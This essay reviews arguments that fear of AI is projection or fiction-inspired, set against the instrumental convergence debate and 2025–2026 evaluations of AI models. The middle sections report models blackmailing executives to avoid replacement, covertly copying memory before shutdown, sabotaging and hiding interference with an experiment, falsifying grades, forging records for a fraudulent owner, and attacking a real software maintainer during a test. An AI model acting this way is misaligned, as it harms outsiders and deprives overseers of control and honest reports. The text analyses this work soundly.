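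Heffernan argues more convincingly that fiction has had a lasting influence on the field. Stanley Kubrick consulted Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and researchers then spent decades asking whether they could build a computer like HAL. *Echoes of myth and magic* adds that Minsky never stopped thinking about how minds might work after reading Isaac Asimov's robot story "Runaround" in 1942, and that he later co-wrote a thriller. But these stories inspired people to build AI at least as much as to fear it, so if an origin in fiction discredits the fear, it should also discredit the ambition to build AI.

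An idea can also start in a novel and be correct. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914). The physicist Leo Szilard had read the book when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and atomic bombs later proved possible.

### A motive does not refute a belief

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the Slate Star Codex post, agrees with Chiang that companies and imaginary superintelligences are alike. He calls both "non-human optimizers", meaning that they pursue a target such as money or strawberries regardless of what else people value. Facebook, he says, in a sense knows that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, since it consists of people who know this, but it has no incentive to act on the knowledge. This is also an answer to Chiang's complaint that a machine as clever as the strawberry picker would ask whether its plan is a good idea, because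 the machine might understand that people would object and carry on anyway.

Alexander accepts that the likeness is real but argues that it isn't evidence against the danger. He points out that a fusion power plant would resemble a star, yet nobody would conclude from this that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one.

Alexander, a psychiatrist, is also reluctant to diagnose projection in people he doesn't know. He describes patients who say their husband hates their children. A careless therapist decides that the patient unconsciously hates the children, and is shocked to learn that the husband is abusing them. Alexander also shows how easy it is to find resemblances, with a parody claiming that superstar physicists like Einstein imagine a universe in which stars suck in everything around them because the physicists themselves take all the money that should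 go to the arts.

He adds that the worry started outside Silicon Valley, with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who he thinks was living in Chicago, and that technology tycoons took it up later. Heffernan's history complicates this slightly, because Bostrom had belonged to the extropians, a small movement that hoped technology would defeat death, and Musk and other technology billionaires later paid for institutes that study the danger. Alexander has the better account of where the argument came from, and Heffernan helps to explain why so many people have heard it, but neither history can settle whether it is sound.

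Some of Alexander's readers thought that Chiang was really writing about capitalism and that Alexander had missed the point. Most of the essay is about capitalism, but Chiang does say that the technologists' fears need not reflect a real threat. His claim about vagueness is also an argument about AI, and Alexander's post doesn't answer it. One reader answered that a mathematician who cared only about theorems, and was powerful enough, might want to rebuild everybody's atoms into a bigger brain for proving them.

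Chiang later addressed the technology more directly. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes Chiang's article on the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design ever better versions of themselves. Chiang found the idea less plausible the more closely he looked at its assumptions. This kind of argument could show that the fear is mistaken, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone in Silicon Valley has been greedy.

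A motive for holding a belief doesn't show that the belief is false, just as being a hypochondriac doesn't rule out having cancer. But a motive can make the belief worthless as evidence. Suppose we think AI is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and then learn that technology executives are afraid of it. If they are projecting, they would be just as afraid of a harmless AI as of a dangerous one, so learning of their fear leaves the odds even. Their fear would be evidence that AI is harmless only if executives were more likely to fear a harmless AI than a dangerous one, and none of these writers gives a reason to think so.

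If the projection thesis is true, we should stop treating billionaires' worry as evidence, but we still have to examine their arguments. We should also be suspicious of the people who aren't worried, since they have motives too. An executive may have a fortune that depends on AI being safe, and a literary scholar may enjoy concluding that engineers misread novels. Alexander jokes that Chiang mistakes AI risk for science fiction because Chiang writes science fiction.

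### Looking for evidence of projection

Projection is supposed to be unconscious, so asking people whether they do it would not help much. But researchers could test each version of the thesis. If Pinker is right, people who like to dominate others should fear power-hungry machines more than equally well-informed people who don't. If Chiang is right, the fear should be most common among people who run aggressive companies. Heffernan's version suggests that those who worry most about rogue machines will say least about the harm that AI companies already do. An experimenter could also remind some engineers of that harm and see whether they became more afraid of rogue machines than engineers who were not reminded.

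None of the three writers reports a test like this. The nearest thing is a study of what people say, *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025), which used language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, where many prominent AI researchers and executives have appeared. The models broke each argument into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion. The September 2026 version has 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral conclusions about extinction and other existential risks. The researchers then grouped the chains by the mechanism they described, and some of the groups are listed below.

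| Argument about existential risk | Side | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| AI with the wrong goals displaces humanity | Pessimistic | 14 |
| The danger is human misuse, because AI has no will of its own | Optimistic | 8 |
| A few people, states or systems use AI to control everyone else | Pessimistic | 7 |
| AI lacks the drives that evolution gave to human beings | Optimistic | 6 |
| Machines rise up, as in *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein* | Pessimistic | 4 |
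| Fiction and culture have taught people to fear AI | Optimistic | 2 |
| The fear comes from the status anxiety of clever men | Optimistic | 1 |

Only three chains explained the fear by fiction or status anxiety. Speakers made Pinker's point about evolution more often, but they used it as a claim about machines, without trying to diagnose the people who disagreed. Most of the pessimists did not describe anything like a film, and seven chains were about AI giving some people or institutions control over everyone else. This is a problem for Heffernan's argument, because at least some people who fear catastrophe readily name human beings as the cause.

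The small numbers do not refute the projection thesis. Truong and colleagues study the reasons people give in public, not where those reasons come from, and a guest who was projecting would offer technical arguments like everyone else. The counts show only that explanations of this kind play a small part in the debate among these speakers, who mostly disagree about how AI works and what it will do next. When the researchers traced disagreements about existential risk to their starting points, about 40 per cent were about causes, 26 per cent were about forecasts and only 11 per cent were about values.

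Other results bear more directly on the three diagnoses, although they cover every kind of AI risk, from job losses to deepfakes. They count against Chiang's version, because although Musk may have been projecting, most of his peers seem not to have been. With the topic held constant, the odds of reaching a pessimistic rather than a neutral conclusion were about 43 per cent lower for the industry's business leaders than for academics, and about 55 per cent lower for its technical staff.

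The evidence supports Pinker's version slightly more, since women's odds of reaching a pessimistic conclusion were about 47 per cent lower than men's. However, an earlier version of the analysis found no significant difference between men and women, and few of the podcast's guests are women. Being male is also a crude proxy for wanting to dominate people.

Across all topics, the odds of a pessimistic conclusion were almost 50 per cent higher after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 than before it. A fear that came entirely from people's own characters should not grow much when the machines improve, so the rise looks like a response to the technology. However, the speakers might also have been responding to the news, or Fridman might have invited gloomier guests.

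### What if the machine does take after its makers?

The likeness between the feared machine and its makers could be real, because people make AI and products often take after the organisations that make them. Supporters of the projection thesis assume that the likeness is imaginary. Chiang says that technology companies care about growth above everything, dislike outside control and rarely ask whether they are doing the right thing. Several of these companies build AI. If Chiang is right about them, then his worries about capitalism are part of the problem of AI risk and "maybe the main problem", as a commenter on the Slate Star Codex post concluded. A company racing its rivals has reasons to test its systems less and release them sooner, whatever its staff would prefer.

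Chiang's description of the industry also undermines Pinker's optimism. Pinker thinks it bizarre to suppose that engineers would leave out safeguards, when the designers of table saws and food processors included them, and he expected progress slow enough to leave "plenty of time" for corrections. In 2015 he remarked that human-level AI was still 15 to 25 years away, as it always had been. AI has advanced much faster than he expected. If its developers are as reckless as Chiang believes, we can't rely on them to build in those safeguards. Pinker and Chiang both play down the danger from superintelligent machines, but Pinker does so partly because he trusts the people who build them, and Chiang gives detailed reasons not to.

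Pinker's argument about evolution has also become less reassuring. No AI had ancestors who fought over mates, but language models learn from human writing, which includes memoirs by tyrants, manuals on negotiation and many accounts of how one group of people defeated or outwitted another. A model can imitate a person's drive for dominance without sharing the biology behind it. Heffernan treats Hinton's remark that AI will have learned manipulation "from us" as projection, but in this light it is a plain statement about training data. Whether models also pick up bad conduct from stories about AI is a separate question, which researchers have begun to test.

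The likeness could also be good news, because people have written down their promises, apologies and laws against tyranny, and a model can learn from those. Competition between companies doesn't obviously favour domineering machines either, because, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun has pointed out, customers mostly want products that do as they are told. An obedient machine with no wish to rule would still extend the power of whoever gave it orders, so the fear of amplified domination would remain.

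Heffernan describes AI companies as heirs of colonialism that treat living things as machines to hack and manipulate. If that is even partly fair, it is a poor reason to feel safer about what they build. It would make more sense to study how their machines behave and see which of the companies' habits have carried over.

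## Does the technical case for AI risk need a machine that wants to dominate?

Pinker thought that people imagine domineering machines because intelligence and the wish to dominate go together in humans. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar point about hostile machines in films in their *Scientific American* article "Don't Fear the Terminator". Other computer scientists replied that a machine could be dangerous without wanting to dominate. Both sides were arguing about imaginary robots, but since 2025 researchers have observed real AI systems in similar situations.

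### Elephants and the will to rule

Zador and LeCun, like Pinker, hold that intelligence does not supply its own goals and that AI systems will lack the drives evolution gave animals, including a survival instinct and an urge to rule. They add that intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and leave more offspring, so people find it hard to imagine an intelligent creature that does not want to be in charge.

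The article's evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone. The article concludes that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

The elephants are good evidence that a creature can be intelligent without wanting to rule. They don't show whether a machine would let people switch it off, since a female elephant with no interest in rank will still run from a hunter. Zador and LeCun's only answer to that question is the premise that machines did not evolve.

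That premise may not hold forever. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) discusses three scientists, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who worry about "evolvable AI". If programs copied themselves with small variations and some copies lasted longer than others, natural selection would favour whatever helped them last. The three think such systems could be dangerous long before they matched human intelligence, just as viruses are dangerous without any intelligence.

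Zador and LeCun expect armies to put AI into weapons and employers to replace workers with it. They write that if robots ever fight a world war, "we will have only ourselves to blame". They accept that people might use machines to dominate others, but reject the idea that machines might inherit the human impulse to do so.

### The coffee robot

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied that it missed the point. His worry is called *instrumental convergence*. Agents with very different goals have the same reasons to stay switched on and to gain resources and power, because an agent that is off or helpless can't achieve much.

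Russell's example was a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose its only objective is to deliver the coffee, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0. There is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. It can disable the switch first, but doing so lowers its chance of success by one percentage point.

- If it leaves the switch alone, its expected success is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90.
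- If it disables the switch, its expected success is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

A robot that chooses the option with the higher expected score will disable its off switch whenever the risk of interruption would lower that score more than disabling the switch would. In Russell's version, the robot has a button that switches off the human instead. Pressing it doesn't lower the score, so even a tiny risk of interruption is enough. The calculation has no term for hatred, pride or a wish to live, and it would be the same if the robot were picking strawberries or filing tax returns.

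Until it delivers the coffee, the robot also has power that nobody can check. That is enough for domination by Pettit's definition, though dominating people is not the robot's goal.

LeCun said that he understood the argument but thought it applied only in a fantasy world where people could build a superintelligent machine but were stupid enough to give it a goal without safeguards. He compared the argument to a warning that cars without brakes would kill people. Once the robot had delivered the coffee, he said, it would have no reason to protect itself. Its makers could correct its objective if it misbehaved, and if all else failed they could build a second machine whose only job was to stop the first. Zador added that attacking people would be a poor plan for a robot because they would fight back. He compared such a plan to answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to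 4, which is correct but unlikely.

Safeguards do work in the coffee example. If the designers subtract 0.1 for touching the switch, disabling it is worth only 0.89, and the robot leaves the switch alone. But the designers have to think of the switch and every other way the robot could avoid being interrupted. It could lock the kitchen door, or wait until its owner had gone out.

Russell's evidence that designers miss things came from Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell answered that the company had therefore put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable because the company had noticed the side effects and changed the objective, as people do with any new technology. Facebook had made the mistake Russell feared and then corrected it. The two disagreed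 about whether people would always be able to correct such mistakes in time, and the episode doesn't settle that, because Facebook's software had no way of stopping its programmers.

Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, tried to mediate. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's survival. Bengio also worried that one power-hungry person might release a dangerous system on purpose, even if everyone else took precautions.

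Nobody in the exchange estimated how often seeking power would help a machine achieve its goal. The researcher Alex Turner, who was then working on a mathematical theory of the problem, complains in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that the debaters should have been discussing that question. Such a theory might begin with a simple case. Suppose a machine's work can end in ten ways, one of which is being switched off, and we choose its goal by ranking the ten endings at random. Being switched off ranks first only one time in ten, so nine goals out of ten give the machine a reason to avoid it. However, designers don't choose goals at random, and they can try to find one that gives the machine no such reason. This calculation is a reason to expect trouble when designers choose goals carelessly, but it doesn't prove that trouble is inevitable.

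### A robot that doubts its orders

Russell's remedy was to stop giving machines a fixed objective. He argued that a machine should be unsure what people want and treat their behaviour, including an attempt to switch it off, as evidence of what they want.

Suppose now that the robot is designed to do what its owner wants but isn't certain what that is. It estimates a 90 per cent chance that the trip to the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner and a 10 per cent chance that it would do harm worth −5, perhaps because a toddler is sitting behind the door. The owner can see whether the trip would do harm and will switch the robot off only if it would.

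- If the robot leaves the switch alone, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90.
- If it disables the switch, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) − 0.01 = 0.39.

The chance of an interruption is still 10 per cent, but the robot now has a reason to allow it. The switch keeps the robot from making a mistake that it would avoid if it knew about the toddler.

The result depends on how much the robot trusts its owner's judgement. Suppose it thinks some interruptions would be errors, in which the owner panics and gives up a good cup of coffee. With these numbers, it goes back to disabling the switch once it believes that more than 85 per cent of interruptions are mistakes. VIKI in *I, Robot* reasons in much the same way, since it thinks human beings are bad judges of their own good. A robot also needs to start with the right range of possibilities, because it can't be unsure whether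 people care about toddlers if it never considers that they might.

LeCun and Bengio have since developed different remedies. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes the case for what LeCun calls "objective-driven AI", a system that by design can only pursue the goals people give it, within the safety limits they set. According to the post, Bengio now thinks that advanced AI should predict how the world works without pursuing goals at all, because goals give a system reasons to protect itself. Most AI agents that companies now sell follow neither plan. They are language models that pursue goals, and their developers train them to behave well but do not make bad behaviour impossible.

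### Blackmail at a fictional company

In 2019 LeCun could fairly say that no AI system pursued objectives on its own in the real world. Language models had begun to do so by 2025, when Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested what 16 of them would do if their goals were threatened. Each model played Alex, an assistant in charge of e-mail at a fictional company. In the main scenario, its instructions were to serve American interests. It then learned from the e-mails that the company was changing course, and that an executive would replace it that afternoon with a system that had opposite aims. It also learned that the executive was having an affair.

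Nobody told the models to use the affair, but the researchers hinted that persuasion had already failed and that nobody could overrule the executive in time, which made blackmail look like the only option that would work. They ran the scenario 100 times with each model. They also tested the threat of replacement without a conflict over goals, and they tested a conflict over goals without the threat in a separate scenario about leaking secret documents to a rival firm. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

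| Model | Blackmail: threat and conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaking secrets: conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

Without a threat or a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked anything, once in 100 runs. The models were therefore not generally inclined to do harm.

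GPT-4.1 behaved much as the coffee robot would. It used blackmail when its replacement would have undone its work, but never when the new system would have carried on with the same priorities. A robot whose only goal is to get coffee delivered has no reason to stop another robot from delivering it. Claude Opus 4, however, blackmailed the executive in 86 per cent of runs even when it had no assigned goal and the e-mails described its successor as a better version with identical aims. In some of these runs models distrusted that description, but in others they asserted that self-preservation mattered. Instrumental convergence alone does not explain such assertions, which are closer to what the films would lead viewers to expect.

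In the leaking tests, by contrast, the models had been told that their positions were safe and that leaking would not increase their influence. They had no need to protect themselves, but all 16 leaked at least sometimes. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, in four opposing pairs, and it leaked under every one. The rate ranged from 2 per cent, when its goal was to put ethical principles first, to 84 per cent, when its goal concerned individual autonomy. Very different goals led to the same bad conduct, as the theory predicts, but how often it occurred depended heavily on the goal.

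The safeguards that LeCun took for granted worked only partly. Explicitly telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its rate of blackmail from 96 to 37 per cent. In an even more contrived scenario, where a model could leave the executive to die by cancelling a call for help, seven of the ten models in the published results did so in more than half of their runs.

The models may have recognised that the scenario was not real. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test, it used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This makes the blackmail harder to dismiss as role-play, though what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour. The larger limitation is that the researchers had ruled out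 the ethical options. They noted that models tended to use ethical methods when any were available, and they knew of no such blackmail in real use at the time.

### Sabotage on principle

In a sequel a year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Some of that progress may depend on models recognising that they are being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent.

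The sequel looked for new failures in models from six companies. An AI auditor played the people and computer systems in each simulated workplace, and the researchers ran most scenarios 20 times per model. In one scenario, an AI research assistant had objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw its consent, and its superiors had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Only one of the 11 other models hid anything, and it did so once. Many interfered openly, by putting the experiment on hold and telling the team.

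Several Claude models cheated when grading whether another model had obeyed its instructions. The other model had plainly refused on ethical grounds. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade 86 per cent of the time when it was told that an honest grade would help train such refusals out of future models. Its error rate fell to 17 per cent when it was told instead that a false grade would discourage refusals.

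These models disobeyed for reasons many people would respect, and none tried to rule anyone or get rich. But the people in charge could not check what the models were doing if the models deceived them, however good the cause. Lynch and colleagues point out that the failures could combine, because companies already use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. An AI grader that shares a saboteur's objection may decline to report the sabotage.

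A machine with no ambitions of its own can still be very useful to a crook if it obeys him. In another scenario, the owner of a failing company wanted help hiding a payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered or created incriminating records for him in all 20 runs, while two other models never did.

The sequel also describes a simulated agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, that was instructed to accept a shutdown gracefully. It first copied its memory to a public website. When its operator asked it to remove the copy, it pretended to comply and made a secret one. This is much closer to a film plot than anything the coffee robot does, but it is a single transcript from a search for alarming behaviour. Lynch and colleagues warn that they developed their scenarios against particular models, so even the rates they report shouldn't be used to rank companies.

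### An attack on a real person

In July 2026 a model did something similar outside a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity challenge in which AI agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In ten of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17, and the other two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

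In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attacked a software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The testers had made such an attack possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that they had deliberately left internet access on, as they normally did, and turned off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its publicly released models. Even so, Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of its task in only nine of its 43 runs.

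Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character, which might have been an honest mistake. In August, Axios reported that the institute did not yet know when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). To find out, the institute's researchers recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation and added evidence that the maintainer was a real and unrelated person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 such additions. When they stopped it and asked, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. After they added a section to its notes telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three out of 25 runs.

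Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments about the maintainer than any other model they analysed, and these always supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which allowed the model to carry on. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers think the most likely motive was to finish the task, but they had too little information about the model's training to be confident.

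They then ran eight models through 100 similar simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, two earlier models in 7 or 8 per cent, and the other four in 1 per cent or less. When Mythos 5 held back, the reason was usually a practical obstacle, such as failing to open an account. When three newer Claude models held back, they usually cited the harm or the limits of their task. They also suspected much more often that the challenge was a test of their conduct, so they may have become better behaved or just better at spotting tests. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs it concluded that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

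The incident is the best evidence so far for Russell's side, because it was a real event and the model had an ordinary assignment. Nobody had threatened Mythos 5 or given it a reason to dislike the maintainer, who was a possible route to the data. But the evidence comes from cybersecurity challenges, in which models are supposed to break into systems. In a separate investigation of four earlier incidents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security as well as the models' own failings. The institute is sharing the transcripts of the July incident with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for a separate review.

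### Would a machine have a reason to resist?

In tests since 2025, several models acted to prevent their own replacement, although nobody had deliberately given them an urge to survive. These results refute the general claim that machines have no reason to resist shutdown, which one might expect to be true if Zador and LeCun were right that machines lack any survival instinct. In some cases the models resisted because of an assigned goal, as Russell predicted. In others they treated survival as valuable in itself, which neither side of the 2019 debate had predicted.

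Zador and LeCun's doubts about domination have held up better. No model in these studies tried to rule people. In the control runs, which had no threat or conflict, the models almost always behaved well. Researchers know much more about how to make models resist their operators in a laboratory than about how often models do so in ordinary use.

LeCun argued in 2019 that developers would build in safeguards because only fools would leave them out. The developers of these systems have tried to do so through training and explicit instructions, but the safeguards sometimes fail. In the July test, competent people also turned some of them off for a sensible reason, to see what the model could do. LeCun could reply that these systems lack the hard limits he recommends. That would be a reason to build them differently, but it wouldn't show that developers will.

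Some of the good conduct may also reflect a lack of ability. In the simulated challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, like Mythos 5, mostly gave practical obstacles as their reason for not completing an attack. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, sometimes did. If practical obstacles hold a model back, its restraint will weaken as it gets better at overcoming them. The newer Claude models may be an exception, unless they behaved well only because they were being tested.

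### Where the films come close

Machines in films often have feelings about people. Smith hates the Matrix and everyone in it, and B1-66ER in *The Animatrix* does not want to die. The coffee robot has no feelings about its owner, and Mythos 5 showed no sign of malice towards the maintainer it attacked. This indifference is less frightening to watch but harder to remedy. Stories about robot revolts suggest that people can appease an enemy or treat a slave justly, but the maintainer could not have improved relations with Mythos 5.

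Many films also treat a machine becoming conscious as the start of the danger. In the Terminator films, Skynet becomes self-aware, and war follows. The technical argument applies whether or not the machine is conscious. To be dangerous, a machine needs only a goal, some understanding of what might stop it and the means to act. Waiting for signs of consciousness before taking precautions would therefore be a mistake, though consciousness would matter a great deal to how people ought to treat the machine.

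Skynet and VIKI each have one mind, so the heroes can win by destroying one computer. Companies run a popular language model as many copies at once, each with its own task. The nine bad runs of Mythos 5 were separate, uncoordinated attempts at a puzzle. Copies can be dangerous without conspiring, because they share the same flaws and may all make the same mistake in the same week. Fiction also has some villains that exist as many copies, such as the Cylons and Smith in the Matrix sequels, who turns everyone in the Matrix into himself.

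Open war is probably the least likely scenario, though it makes the best cinema. Zador was right that attacking people is risky for a machine, and a machine that people depend on has no need to do it. If a company relied on AI agents to write its software, run its accounts and check one another's work, it could still switch them off, but it might not be able to operate without them. Councillor Hamann's tour of Zion's engineering level in *The Matrix Reloaded* illustrates this problem better than any of the battles in the series.

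Some older films are closer to the technical argument than their reputations suggest. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a computer assigned to prevent war concludes that the surest way is to take control of both sides' missiles. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet attacks after its frightened operators try to switch it off. It wants to survive, as Zador and LeCun complain, but a machine that cared only about its mission would also have reason to attack at that point.

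HAL is the closest of all. Scientific American's article describes HAL as turning on the crew in an act of self-preservation, which is accurate but incomplete. After learning by lip-reading that the astronauts mean to disconnect it, HAL tells one of them, Dave Bowman, that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it. The sequel, *2010* (1984), explains that HAL's designers built it to process information accurately and without concealment, but officials then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who were awake. HAL could not obey both instructions while the astronauts were asking questions.

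The models in Anthropic's 2025 tests were in a position much like HAL's. They had been assigned a goal, but the companies using them now wanted something else, and the e-mails they were assigned to read revealed a plan to replace them. Many of the models treated the people as the obstacle, as HAL does in the film, although the officials who gave HAL its contradictory orders are safely back on Earth.

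## Do these stories change what audiences believe about AI?

Even if HAL resembles some real AI systems, *2001* may not have changed anyone's mind about computers. Many people assume that such films have made the public afraid of AI. Social scientists have tested parts of this assumption with surveys, experiments and interviews, but seldom with the films people have in mind.

### Cultivation theory and its limits

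The usual starting point is *cultivation theory*, which George Gerbner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s to explain the effects of television. According to the theory, long exposure to a medium's recurring portrayals shapes what audiences believe about the real world. Murder is far more common in television dramas than in real life, so Gerbner expected heavy viewers to think the world more dangerous than it is. The effect builds up over years and doesn't depend on any single programme persuading viewers.

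Later researchers applied cultivation theory to particular genres, including science fiction, and distinguished two effects. First-order cultivation concerns estimates of fact, such as how soon a technology will arrive, and second-order cultivation concerns attitudes, such as whether to welcome it. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, use both ideas to study views of AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. They treat news as a more cognitive influence and entertainment as a more emotional one. Separating estimates from attitudes is useful because a person could watch many robot films, expect no revolt and still feel uneasy.

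Studies of whether these stories change beliefs about AI usually look for associations between what people watch and what they think. An association can appear even if the films have no effect. In a hypothetical group of 200 people, 100 follow news about military technology. Of these, 80 watch a lot of science fiction, compared with 20 of the other 100. Whatever films they watch, 60 per cent of the news followers oppose robot weapons, and 30 per cent of the others do. Opposition would then be 54 per cent among people who watch a lot of science fiction and 36 per cent among the rest.

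- Among the 100 heavy viewers, 80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.3 = 54 oppose the weapons.
- Among the 100 light viewers, 20 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.3 = 36 oppose them.

The entire gap of 18 percentage points comes from the news. Researchers can correct for the effect of news, or of any trait, only if the survey asked about it. The causation could also run the other way, if anxious people choose films about what makes them anxious.

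Science fiction viewers also don't seem hostile to technology in general. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, people who watched more science fiction gave more support to mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and terraforming (making other planets habitable), two inventions that exist only in stories and proposals. They did so although the genre often makes both look alarming. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, for instance, a man keeps uploaded minds imprisoned as servants. On a five-point scale, each step up in viewing went with about 0.3 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 for terraforming, after adjustments for age, income, politics and other traits. Each step up in following science news went with about 0.4 points more support for both. Perhaps a frightening story can still make an invention look exciting, or perhaps people who like the idea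 of uploading their minds watch more science fiction.

### Experiments with films, labels and articles

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see the film or read the text, so each group should have a similar share of fans. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter used this method to study opinions of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making each decision. They summarised their 2018 study for Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public.

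Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films they had seen from a list of Hollywood hits, several of which featured killer robots. Half the sample answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first half had just been reminded of the films when they gave their views. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's views. Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

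People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the keenest viewers were even more opposed when they were asked about films first. The first result is a correlation, so the films may not have caused the opposition. The second is better evidence because the order of the questions was random, and it suggests that fans draw on films when reminded of them. But it comes from a small part of the sample, and such results often fail to replicate. Naming a film is also a much weaker treatment than showing it.

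In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students, mostly women in their early twenties, to watch one of two 2012 films in full. *Robot & Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who befriends his service robot. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, has nothing to do with robots and is about three journalists and a man who says he is building a time machine.

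The students who saw *Robot & Frank* had a clearer idea of what a service robot could do, by a full point on a five-point scale. It is uncertain whether they were more willing to use one, because their average was only 0.16 points higher and, with so few students, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.7. The results were almost the same two weeks later.

The researchers nevertheless reported an indirect effect on willingness of 0.30 points, the product of three estimates (1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79). Seeing the film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more agreement that such robots fitted the student's own principles, and each extra point of agreement went with 0.79 points more willingness to use one. However, only seeing the film was randomly assigned. The other two estimates are correlations, and students who already liked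 robots may have answered both sets of questions favourably. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of robots may also have put some students off, which would explain why the overall effect was so small. They add that a film about dangerous technology might have had more negative results.

Dystopian fiction can change political attitudes, at least for a short time. In three experiments, Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, found that it made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. It did not reduce their trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it, as many commentators had supposed. One experiment compared the fiction with news footage of real protests, including tear gas, water cannon and bloody injuries, and the footage had little effect. Writing in *Good Authority*, Jones and Paris put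 the effect of the fiction at seven to eight percentage points, about the same as in their earlier experiments.

This is the clearest effect of fiction in any of the experiments, but we can learn little from it about fear of machines. The genre's villains are usually human rulers, as in *The Hunger Games*, where a government forces children to fight to the death on television. The researchers also asked only whether rebellion could be justified, not whether people expected it to become necessary.

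The most recent experiment used articles instead of stories. Critics often complain that journalists write about AI as if it were a person, which might have the same effect as a talking robot in a film. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this between January and May 2026 with 718 American adults. Each read seven or eight pages about either language models or the recommendation systems that online shops and video sites use. Half of the texts described AI in human terms, such as saying that models "think", and the other half put the same content in plainer terms.

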